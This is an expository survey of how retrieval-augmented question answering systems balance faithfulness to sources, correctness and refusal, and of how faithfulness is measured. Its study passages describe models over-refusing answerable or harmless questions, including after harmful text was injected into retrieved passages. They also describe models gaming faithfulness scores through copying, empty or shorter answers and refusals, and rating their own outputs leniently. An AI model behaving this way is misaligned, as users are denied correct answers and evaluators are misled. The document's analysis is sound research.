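# Faithfulness, Refusal and Lost Correct Answers in Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering

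## How a retrieval-augmented system answers or refuses

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program that has learned to write by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text. A search component first retrieves the passages in a collection of documents that best match the question. The system adds these passages to the model's prompt, the text it receives as input, and the model then writes its answer. Companies use RAG to build chatbots that answer from their own manuals and policies, and web assistants use it to answer from current pages, since neither kind of text is likely to be in the model's training data.

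People who use a retrieval-augmented system generally want a true answer that they can find in the documents. Usually one answer meets both needs. When the search doesn't return the answer, the model can still write one using what it learned in training, but that answer may be true or invented. A developer can instead instruct the model to answer only from the retrieved passages and to decline otherwise. This tends to reduce invention, but it also makes the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly, and nobody can tell in advance how many.

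*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, introduced the method and its name. Their system connected a language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

### The path of one question

Setiawan (2026) uses the question "who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. The answer is Tami Lynn. A retrieval system answers such a question in three steps, which Stolfo (2024) describes in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*. A search returns a fixed number of documents, software combines them with the question to form a prompt, and the model generates an answer from the prompt.

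The documents are split beforehand into short passages, and the search scores each passage against the question. One common scoring rule, BM25, counts the words that the question and passage share and gives rare words more weight, so it favours passages that contain the song's title. Another uses a neural network to convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Passages whose numbers are close to the question's score well even if the wording differs. Setiawan combines the two scores with equal weight and keeps the five highest-scoring passages.

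Software then pastes the five passages into the prompt, usually under a heading such as "Context", and adds the question and an instruction. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the prompt and the model's parameters. The model does not switch between copying from the passages and recalling from training, and a name in the answer has no label showing which of the two it came from.

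The weak point is the first step, the search, which ranks passages against each other and so returns the top ones even when none are relevant. If the collection holds nothing about Tami Lynn, the system will still deliver five passages, perhaps on other soul singers or other songs about running away. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, point out that a failed search therefore looks the same to the model as a successful one. They measured the effect with 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed every passage of the articles that held the answer, and any other passage that contained the answer's wording, but left the search otherwise unchanged. Every model they tried gave wrong answers to a large share of these questions. In 65% of the wrong answers, the model had copied a stretch of text from one of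 the irrelevant passages.

### Two sources for one answer

The model can draw on two sources for an answer. One is the retrieved context, which is the set of passages in its prompt. The other is its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from training alone. This knowledge is called parametric because it is stored in the model's parameters, and it is informally called "memory".

Retrieval-augmented systems could answer some questions from the model's memory from the start. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test set of real Google queries, for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its documents would have scored zero on these questions.

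The share has since grown a great deal, at least for the largest models. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the evidence from the index, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered about 4% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 41%. The questions were about Wikipedia facts, which makes recall easier because language models train on Wikipedia. The same models would have almost nothing to recall about a company's internal price list.

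A model that answers correctly without adequate passages may not be relying on memory alone. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, report that then-leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages did not hold enough information for a definite answer. Some of those correct answers remained after the researchers excluded every question that the model could answer without passages. A passage that lacks the full answer can evidently narrow the possibilities enough for the model to supply the rest from memory.

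### Faithful and correct

An answer is *faithful* if the retrieved context supports every claim in it. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) counts information as faithful if the supplied text states it or a reader could infer it from that text. An answer is *correct* if it matches the true answer (in a test, the reference answer), wherever the model got it.

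Neither property guarantees the other. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) labelled the two separately in answers to queries from a commercial search engine. One group of annotators compared each sentence with the supporting documents. A separate annotator, who could search the web and consult reference works, then judged whether the sentence was true. The song question gives an example of each of the four possible combinations, and the last row of the table shows a refusal.

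| What the search returned | Response | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage with Tami Lynn as the singer | "Tami Lynn" | Yes | Yes |
| The same passage, with the name altered to Anne Archer | "Anne Archer" | Yes | No |
| Five passages, none of them about this song | "Tami Lynn", from memory | No | Yes |
| The same five passages | "Irma Thomas", copied from a passage about a different song | No | No |
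| The same five passages | "The passages do not name the singer." | No claim about the singer | No claim about the singer |

Setiawan took passages that contained the right answer and replaced it with a wrong one of the same type. He gave each altered passage to three small models, along with four passages that did not contain the answer. When the models answered, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted error and 4.3% gave the right answer. The models had little knowledge of their own to contradict the passage, since they got only 12% of the same questions right without any passages. Outside such experiments, answers that are faithful but wrong usually come from inaccurate or outdated sources, according to Ma and colleagues.

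The value of a correct but unsupported answer depends on who is asking. "Tami Lynn" is right for a pub quiz, but a lawyer who has to cite a source can do little with it, and to the user it looks no different from "Irma Thomas" in the row below. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, claims that users of knowledge-heavy applications often care more about being able to verify an answer than about whether it is correct. That is plausible for law or medicine, but Commey gives no evidence for it.

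Such answers were already common in older systems. Stolfo searched both the retrieved passages and the models' training text for support. Even with Falcon 180B, the largest model he tried, about a quarter of the output that contained a correct answer had support in neither. (The search of the training text was approximate, so some of that output may have had a source that it missed.)

In the "Irma Thomas" row, the answer is unfaithful even though the name appears in the retrieved context. The passage connects Irma Thomas with a different song and does not support the claim that she sang this one. Checking whether the words of an answer occur somewhere in the passages is therefore a poor test of faithfulness.

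Some cases are borderline. Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked when George Orwell wrote *1984* and given a document that says the book was published in 1949. The model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, but he wrote it in 1948. They treat this as over-reliance on an accurate but misleading source. On a strict reading, though, the answer is unfaithful as well as wrong, because the document doesn't say when Orwell wrote the book. A lenient checker would pass the answer as faithful because the title and year match the document.

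### Refusal as a fifth response

A refusal gives no answer to the question because evidence or knowledge is lacking. Many papers call it abstention, which Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define simply as the refusal to answer a query. It fits none of the four combinations above, since there is no claim about the singer to compare with the passages or with the truth. (It may contain a claim about the *passages*, and that claim can be false: a model can report that the name is missing when it is there.)

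Researchers score refusals differently. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems for businesses, lets a response that admits missing evidence count as faithful, and also as incorrect if the question had an answer. Setiawan gives refusals zero for accuracy and tracks them with separate measures. If refusals count as faithful, a system that refuses every question could get a perfect faithfulness score. Counting refusals separately from answers avoids this.

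A response can also fall between an answer and a refusal. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, in which a model declines and then guesses anyway. Most benchmarks have categories only for answers and refusals, but *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, has a separate category for such hedged responses.

Tests of whether a system can decline to answer when it should are older than retrieval-augmented generation. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which tested this on a large scale in reading comprehension. It added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph did not answer, though each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer.

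Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) separates refusals in which a model *cannot* comply, because it lacks information or ability, from those in which it *should not*, because the request is harmful. The trade-off between faithfulness and correct answers concerns the "cannot" kind, but safety refusals can also affect a retrieval system. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) mixed harmful text into the retrieved passages and found that one small model declined 53.4% of harmless questions.

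### Three prompts, from loose to strict

The cheapest way to influence which response the model gives is to change the instruction in the prompt. Here are three versions, each stricter than the one before:

1. "Answer the question."
2. "Answer the question using the passages below."
3. "Answer only from the passages below. If the answer is not there, say so."

The first instruction lets the model use either source. The second directs it to the passages but does not rule out memory, and does not specify what to do if the passages don't help. The third rules out memory and lets the model decline to answer if the passages don't help. An instruction that confines the model to the retrieved context, as the third does, is called a *grounding instruction*.

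Grounding instructions do not always include the way out. Maskey and colleagues use a prompt with the sentence "Use only the information given in the contexts" and no mention of what to do if the information is missing. Taken literally, that leaves the model with no permitted answer when the search has failed, and no explicit permission to decline. Setiawan tests the two parts separately. His baseline is "Answer the question using ONLY the provided context", and a stricter version adds that the model should abstain if the context lacks the necessary information. (Even his baseline leaves the door ajar, because the models have to fill in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain".)

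Developers often adopt the strict version after a failure. In a typical case that Commey describes, a team rewrites a prompt to make its assistant more helpful, the assistant starts to answer confidently from inadequate sources, and the team adds an instruction to decline when evidence is lacking. The instruction is a sensible fix, but it has a drawback that testing faithfulness alone will not reveal.

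Suppose a system receives 100 questions, and the retrieved passages contain the right answer to 70 of them. For the other 30, the passages contain nothing useful, but the model can answer 10 correctly from memory and will guess wrongly on 20. Suppose also that the model makes no mistakes in interpreting the passages and follows the prompt exactly.

| | "Answer the question" | "Answer only from the passages, or say the answer is not there" |
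|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 0 |
| Refusals | 0 | 30 |
| Share of answers that are faithful | 70% | 100% |

The strict prompt raises faithfulness from 70% to 100% but lowers the number of correct answers from 80 to 70. It removes all 30 answers that the passages do not support, and 10 of those were correct. The model has no reliable way to remove only the wrong ones, because the instruction requires support from the passages and makes no exception for answers the model gets right without it.

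Real models lose correct answers in two further ways. First, they misjudge the passages and refuse even when the passages contain the answer. When Setiawan allowed his models to abstain, 45.8% of the answers they gave up despite having good passages had been correct. Second, they follow a wrong source and replace a true answer with a false one. A model that can recall the correct answer, Tami Lynn, but keeps to the altered passage will answer "Anne Archer" instead of refusing, which makes its answer more faithful to the passage but less correct.

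A strict refusal policy also loses more correct answers when the model can recall more. Chandradevan and colleagues report figures for questions with the evidence removed, from which the losses can be roughly estimated. If Qwen3-8B had refused all of these questions, it would have lost about 4 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 82 wrong ones, a clearly worthwhile trade. Claude Opus 5.5 would have lost about 41 correct answers and avoided about 51 wrong ones.

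## When refusing is the right response

Whether Claude Opus 5.5 would be wrong to give up those 41 correct answers depends on what the system is for. Every refusal would be right if the system is meant to report what its documents say, because the documents held no answer, but 41 in every 100 refusals would be wrong if it is only meant to give true answers. Judging refusals by the documents requires a test of whether the documents contain an answer, and much recent work uses the one Joren and colleagues proposed.

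### Sufficient context

A question Q paired with a retrieved context C has sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". Plausible means roughly that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Less formally, the context must contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialised knowledge that the context does not supply.

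A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient. If the passage instead explains what a 404 error is and lists causes such as mistyped addresses and deleted pages, it is highly relevant but insufficient.

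The label deliberately requires no reference answer, because a system in use has none to consult. A context can therefore be sufficient and wrong. The passage that Setiawan altered is sufficient because it supports a definite answer about who sang the song, even though that answer is false. The passage about CERN is also sufficient, although the story of room 404 is a popular myth. Checking whether the passages support a known answer is a different test. Any context that passes it is sufficient, but a sufficient context can fail it, for example when two people share a name and the passages fully answer the question for one of them while the answer key has the other.

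### Where the definition strains

Joren and colleagues work through several hard cases, starting with "multi-hop" questions, which require facts from more than one place. A reader may combine facts stated in the context, but may not invent the link between them. For example, a context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

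Sufficiency is harder to judge when the question is ambiguous. Suppose the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because it has the answer whichever Mia the user means. That seems right if the system may reply with both sports. A system that has to name one still has to guess, so whether the context is sufficient depends on the form the answer may take.

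In another example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says "Ali lives in Paris". The paper calls this context insufficient because Paris could be in France or in Texas. Read literally, the formal definition would make it sufficient, since France is surely a plausible answer given that sentence. The judgment must therefore rest on the informal word "definitive", taken to mean that the context has to rule out rival answers as well as suggest one.

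If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, the paper counts it as sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. The context doesn't state this, so the reader has to supply the geography from memory. Ali could still live in Texas and be on holiday, but the paper claims only near-certainty. Judging sufficiency therefore requires some background knowledge, and the definition excludes only the "specialised" kind, without specifying where that begins. A rule against using memory can't be absolute, because understanding the passages already requires some background knowledge.

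A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how far short a context falls. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) give the example of a question asking which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The answer in their database is familial hyperlipidemia, a specific inherited condition, but a retrieved passage may say only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia. The definition labels this passage insufficient, the same as one that mentions no disease. Yet the hyperlipidemia passage rules out nearly every wrong answer, and a system could truthfully report the broader category.

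Questions with several parts raise a similar problem. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires, and whether a given grade average is enough. The assistant's material covers only the degree and the English score, so the context is insufficient for the whole question. The assistant should answer those two parts and decline the third rather than refuse the whole question, which is why Mohammadi scores each part separately.

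### A model as judge of sufficiency

Labelling thousands of question-and-context pairs by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues used a language model, which they call an autorater. They prompt it to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any arithmetic and hidden assumptions, answer them, and then output 1 if the context is sufficient to answer the main question or 0 if it is not. The prompt includes one worked example, about the year the publisher of a Roald Dahl booklet on railway safety ceased to exist.

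People had labelled 115 question-context pairs, judging the context sufficient in 55% of them. The pairs were deliberately difficult, often with a name from the question appearing in a context that did not answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model from Google, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs, disagreeing on eight. Without the worked example, agreement fell to 87%. A crude check for whether the reference answer's wording appears anywhere in the context agreed on 81%. With only 115 pairs, Gemini's true accuracy with the example could easily be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

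*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested the same prompt on a harder task with a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna. Each question came with two contexts, one that answers it and one that narrowly fails to. For "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", the sufficient context names the director and gives his year of birth, while the insufficient one replaces the passage about his birth with one about an award. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, where 1 means always rating the sufficient context higher and 0.5 is chance.

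This figure is not comparable with 93%, because a rater that outputs only 0 or 1 often gives both members of a pair the same label, and Chen and colleagues count each such tie as half a point. It does suggest that a strong model still misjudges near misses fairly often. Their small purpose-built scorer did better, at 0.837, without generating any text. Google has put the idea into a product. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers.

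### Two standards for the same refusal

Under the *evidence standard*, a system should refuse when the retrieved context is insufficient and answer otherwise. The *ability standard* instead calls for refusal when the model would answer wrongly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, use the ability standard. They ask the model each question repeatedly to find out which ones it reliably answers correctly, and they count a refusal as over-refusal when the model should have been able to answer.

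| Retrieved context | The model's answer would be | Evidence standard | Ability standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct | Answer | Answer |
| Sufficient | Wrong | Answer | Refuse |
| Insufficient | Correct | Refuse | Answer |
| Insufficient | Wrong | Refuse | Refuse |

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gives a real example of the third row. Fasolino asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which team the American football player Kaepernick played for. Without passages, the model correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers". When it was given passages that didn't contain the answer and told to use only those passages, it replied "Not enough information". This reply is right by the evidence standard but a false refusal by the ability standard, because the model could answer correctly without the passages. Benchmarks built on different standards would score the reply in opposite ways, so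 two published "over-refusal rates" may not be comparable.

The standards also differ in who can apply them and when. Checking whether a model would answer wrongly requires an answer key, so a live system can only estimate this, for instance from the model's confidence. The result also depends on the model, so a refusal that is proper for Qwen3-8B may be false for Claude Opus 5.5. Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, whichever model reads them. This is mostly right, although the Ali example shows that the reader's background knowledge also has some influence.

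Some researchers follow neither standard strictly. Joren and colleagues, who defined sufficient context, want a system to answer when the context and the model's memory together are enough. They call automatic refusal on insufficient context "heavy-handed" and prefer to weigh the sufficiency label together with the model's confidence. Setiawan wants the system to refuse when the passages are missing or misleading, even though a misleading passage can be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

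### The argument for refusing without evidence

The case for the evidence standard comes down to three premises:

1. The system's job is to report what its sources contain.
2. When the sources do not support an answer, any answer rests on the model's unchecked memory.
3. Unchecked memory is not good enough for this use.

If all three hold, the system should refuse whenever the context is insufficient.

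Whoever builds a question-answering system decides whether its job is to report its sources. That job suits a company's internal assistant. Google Research gives the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X, when the project's documents contain only the server's ID. The model's general knowledge of servers would not help the employee. The job suits a general-purpose assistant much less well, because its users mostly want the truth and use the sources as a means to it. Even where the system should only report its sources, a bare refusal leaves out useful information. A faithful report would give the server's ID and say that the specifications are missing.

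Leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly with insufficient context, which complicates the claim that an unsupported answer rests on memory. Joren and colleagues examined such answers and list eight varied explanations for them.

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. A model that guesses has even odds on a yes/no question, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, or on a question with two options, such as which of two bands has more members. It may also guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question. For example, if asked for the spouse of "a cast member" of *King of the Mountain*, it has to pick a cast member first.

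Other answers come from the passages except for one step, which the model supplies from memory. In one example, the question is who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse and the title is a video game, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. In another, the context lists the actresses in a film, and the model has to recall which of them had a role in the sitcom *Married... with Children*.

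In two of the eight explanations, the context was arguably sufficient. In one, the question takes many steps to answer. For example, to find how many cyclists won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year, the model has to cross-reference lists of races and winners. In the other, either the sufficiency rater or the model that graded the answers made a mistake. The last explanation is that the model knew the answer from training and would have given it without any passages. The researchers suspect that this explains most of the cases, but the list doesn't show how many cases fall under each explanation.

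Sorted this way, the lost correct answers are a weaker objection to the evidence standard than the headline figure suggests. Lucky guesses are not a real loss, because the same guessing produces wrong answers about as often. Mislabelled contexts are the rater's errors, and a better rater would let the model answer. The real losses under a strict refusal policy are correct answers that the model reliably remembers or reaches by using memory to complete a partial passage.

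How many there are depends heavily on the questions. MuSiQue is a public set of multi-step questions, and on its questions with insufficient context GPT-4o was right 61% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% and the smaller Gemma 2 27B 10%. On the 115 pairs with human labels, which the researchers had chosen to be hard, the picture is different:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | refused | wrong | Insufficient: correct | refused | wrong |
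|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

If Gemini 1.5 Pro had refused all 52 pairs with insufficient context, it would have lost 5 correct answers and avoided 21 wrong ones. GPT-4o would have lost 12 correct answers and avoided 8 wrong ones, which is a worse result than answering unless a wrong answer is much worse than a refusal. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the same refusal rule can help one model and hurt another of the same generation. Even with sufficient context (the left half of the table), the models were wrong 3–25% of the time, and the evidence standard does not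 prevent those errors.

The remaining premise is that a model's unchecked memory is not good enough. This premise is strongest for private documents, facts that have changed, and users who have to check a source, and it applies differently in each case.

With private documents, the model has almost nothing to recall, so any specific answer would probably be invented, and under both standards it should refuse. The ability standard may not be enough alone, because the model's own confidence may not reveal which answers are invented. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that generate an answer and then assess it, using fabricated news events that no model could have memorised. The methods scored 0.503–0.520 at telling sufficient from insufficient context, where chance is 0.5. The model that generated the answers had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

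Changed facts are riskier, because the model remembers an answer that used to be right. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of how many food allergens must appear on American labels. The number rose from eight to nine when sesame was added in 2023, so a model with older training data would naturally say eight. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem, built from updates to the video game *Minecraft*. One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the correct answer is 4. The game's wiki documented the item only after the cutoff date of the benchmark's search index. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, said 8. Qwen3 32B, which had retrieved pages listing other kinds of horse armor, said that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points. Gemma 4 31B said that the context did not contain the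 answer.

Thakur and colleagues call the Qwen response a *premise denial* and score it as a failure. That seems right, since old documents can't show that a thing does not exist now. The simple contrast between answering and refusing misses this kind of response, which sounds cautious but makes a claim that neither the passages nor the model's training can support.

The two standards disagree when users must check a source, because even a correct answer may be of no use to them without one. For private or changed facts, the model would usually be wrong, so refusing is right by either standard. Mohammadi thinks the worst answer for the reader is a mixed one that gets the covered parts right but adds a claim the source does not make.

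The premise looks weak when a casual user asks about stable public facts. Someone who asks about Kaepernick's team gains nothing from being told that the search failed. The evidence standard therefore suits systems whose users need answers that come from the documents. For a general assistant, the ability standard is closer to what people want, but nobody can apply it directly while the system is running.

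### Whether retrieval makes models less willing to refuse

Models do not reliably follow instructions about when to refuse. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents did not contain the answer. The models still answered 40–99% of the questions with insufficient context, and they refused up to 30% of those with sufficient context. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, found a similar problem in Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, older model. It gave a false answer 54.3% of the time on Wikipedia pages that did not contain the answer, even though it was told to say when the answer was missing.

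One suspicion is that retrieval itself is to blame, because a page of relevant-looking text makes the model overconfident. Joren and colleagues compared refusals with and without retrieval, using models released between May and August 2024:

| Model | Refused without retrieval | Refused with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

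Much of the drop in Gemini's refusals may be healthy, although it has been described as paradoxical. Without retrieval, Gemini refused 100% of the questions in FreshQA, whose answers change over time, so refusing without a source is sensible. With retrieval, it refused 18.6%. The retrieved pages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model that followed the evidence standard perfectly would have refused the other 22.6%. The total can't show whether Gemini refused the right questions, but it is hardly evidence of a collapse.

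Rashtchian and Juan report a more alarming result, with Gemma's wrong answers rising from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers the whole test set and the second covers only the questions for which retrieval had failed, which are probably harder.

In newer tests that isolate the unanswerable questions, by contrast, retrieval mostly made models refuse more often. Thakur and colleagues ran 27 models, some of them in two settings, on 300 questions that neither the index nor (as far as they could establish) the models' training could answer. The average rate of correct refusal rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with a single search, a statistically significant increase in 38 of 40 configurations. The average fell to 46.4% when the models could ask for further searches. *MuninAI* (2026), a study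 of research assistants that answer from scientific abstracts, reports that retrieval raised refusals from 22.6% to 74.9% in Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% in Qwen3.8. The models treated the absence of a value from the abstracts as proof that they could not answer, and their overall scores fell.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that search lowered the rate of correct refusal by 12.8% on average. It tested models on questions that no document can settle, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or what the capital of "Georgia" is when the user hasn't said which Georgia. Most of the decline comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from about 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2's rate did not fall.

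Whether a model refuses seems to depend more on what the retrieved passages contain than on whether retrieval is used at all. Xie and colleagues sorted unanswerable questions by what the search had returned. Models correctly refused only 16–20% of the time when every retrieved document appeared to support some answer, but 89–99% of the time when every document indicated that the question had no answer. Rayeed and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in three models of 7–8 billion parameters, using questions about drugs and diseases. Compared with no page at all, a page with no information about the answer raised refusals by 28.5 percentage points, while a page that named only the broader family of diseases raised them by 14.7. When models given the broader name did answer, they were right only 45–59% of the time.

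## Measuring faithfulness, refusal and correctness together

To describe how a near-miss page affects a model, Rayeed and colleagues needed to measure both how often the model refuses and how often it is right when it answers. Faithfulness is a third measure, and developers often start with it because software can compute it without reference answers. But a system can raise its faithfulness score by answering fewer questions.

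### The faithfulness score

RAGAS, an open-source evaluation package, computes the score in three steps, which *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) sets out:

1. List all the claims in the response.
2. Check whether each claim follows from the retrieved context.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

Suppose a passage names Tami Lynn as the singer, and the model answers "Tami Lynn sang it, and it was a hit in Britain." The passage supports the first of these two claims but does not mention the second, so the faithfulness score is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Both claims are true, but that does not affect the score.

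A language model usually extracts the claims. To check them, evaluators use either an entailment model or a model judge. An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, and it can be small. *MuninAI* uses MiniCheck, which has under a billion parameters, so that a research group's questions and answers never leave its own machines. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the passages and written instructions.

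The details of the check affect the result. In a 2025 competition for retrieval-augmented systems, which the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes, the organisers compared each claim with the passages one at a time and kept the best match. This works badly for claims that combine sources. The answer about Bob's birthplace, for example, would fail this check if the two facts it rests on were in separate passages. (The organisers also scored only the first 300 words of each response, to save money.)

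*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, passing a response only if every claim that needs support has it. A response with nine supported claims out of ten would score 0.9 under the RAGAS formula and 0 under this rule.

Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, scored answers with GPT-5.1 and then had Claude Opus 4.7 score 220 examples using the same instructions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.44. Levy and colleagues conclude that comparisons between systems hold when the judge changes, but exact scores do not. Mohammadi replaced a small judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same responses. The measured rate of added claims rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for answers that Haiku had written, and from 0.26 to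 0.41 for answers from a Llama model. Haiku was evidently a lenient judge in general, and it may have been more lenient towards its own answers.

Human ratings have a different weakness. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people rated the faithfulness of a working system's responses at 4.78 out of 5 on average. They nearly all gave top marks, yet a standard measure of their agreement came out at 0.01, which would normally mean that they agreed no better than chance. The measure is unreliable when ratings vary so little.

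### High scores for unhelpful responses

A refusal makes no claim about the subject of the question, so the RAGAS faithfulness formula would divide zero by zero. Whoever writes the software has to decide what to report instead. Counting the refusal as perfectly faithful rewards a system for refusing, and counting it as zero penalises correct refusals. Leaving it out of the average hides how many refusals there were.

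*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) calls the first of these problems "Faithfulness Masking". Its faithfulness measure counts only the absence of invented content. When given a prompt that warned against making things up, ChatGPT-5-mini scored highest on faithfulness in the same conditions in which it failed to extract the requested facts.

Mohammadi ran into the opposite problem when RAGAS treated "I don't have that information" as a claim that the context did not support. It scored all twenty hand-labelled responses below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported additions. These responses mostly answered some parts of a question and declined others, which is appropriate when the context covers only part of the question. Whether an admission of missing information raises or lowers a faithfulness score can therefore depend on the evaluation.

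*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 250 biomedical questions. Oddly, its faithfulness score was higher without retrieved passages (0.978) than with any of five retrieval methods (0.893 to 0.902). A separate score for how directly the answers addressed the questions was lower without passages (0.287) than with them (0.658 to 0.701).

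Bal and Puhan attribute the score to how their software, DeepEval, measures faithfulness, not to the model making no claims. DeepEval counts the claims that *contradict* the context, and nothing can contradict an empty context. The RAGAS formula counts the claims that the context *supports*, so it should give any claim made without passages a zero. Two common packages would thus give nearly opposite faithfulness scores to the same response.

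Short answers also have an advantage. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a response with one claim passes the all-or-nothing rule 95% of the time, while a response with ten claims passes about 60% of the time. Scoring the share of supported claims removes this effect, because the expected share is 95% at any length. Even then, a system can raise its score by leaving out the claims least likely to be supported.

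These weaknesses become more serious when developers train a model to score well. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) lists the shortcuts that appear, including copying the passages, writing sentences with no content, refusing, and giving shorter answers. In its experiments with Llama models, penalising copying shortened the answers to 56–89% of their original length.

### FACTS Grounding and evasive answers

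One remedy is to check separately whether the response does what the user asked. Google DeepMind (2024) built this check into FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long-form answers. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request (for example, to answer a question or summarize the document), and an instruction to use only the document. Language models judge whether the response sufficiently addresses the request and whether the document supports it. A response that fails either check counts as inaccurate.

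In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this, but the response doesn't name any reasons, so the judges should disqualify it.

The second version of the benchmark, from December 2025, keeps the prompts and the disqualification rule but has new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, whose scores are averaged. Using judges from different companies limits favouritism. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the first version, reports that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. In that version, disqualifying evasive responses lowered scores by only 1–5%, so either few responses were evasive or the judges missed many of them. When the second version was released, Gemini 2.5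 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%.

The judges make many mistakes about individual responses. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were properly supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human ratings 75.9% of the time and GPT-5 71.6% of the time. A judge that marked every response as supported would have agreed more often than either, but it would never identify an unsupported response. The researchers sensibly chose their judges by a measure that gives supported and unsupported responses equal weight. The counts below follow from their published agreement rates.

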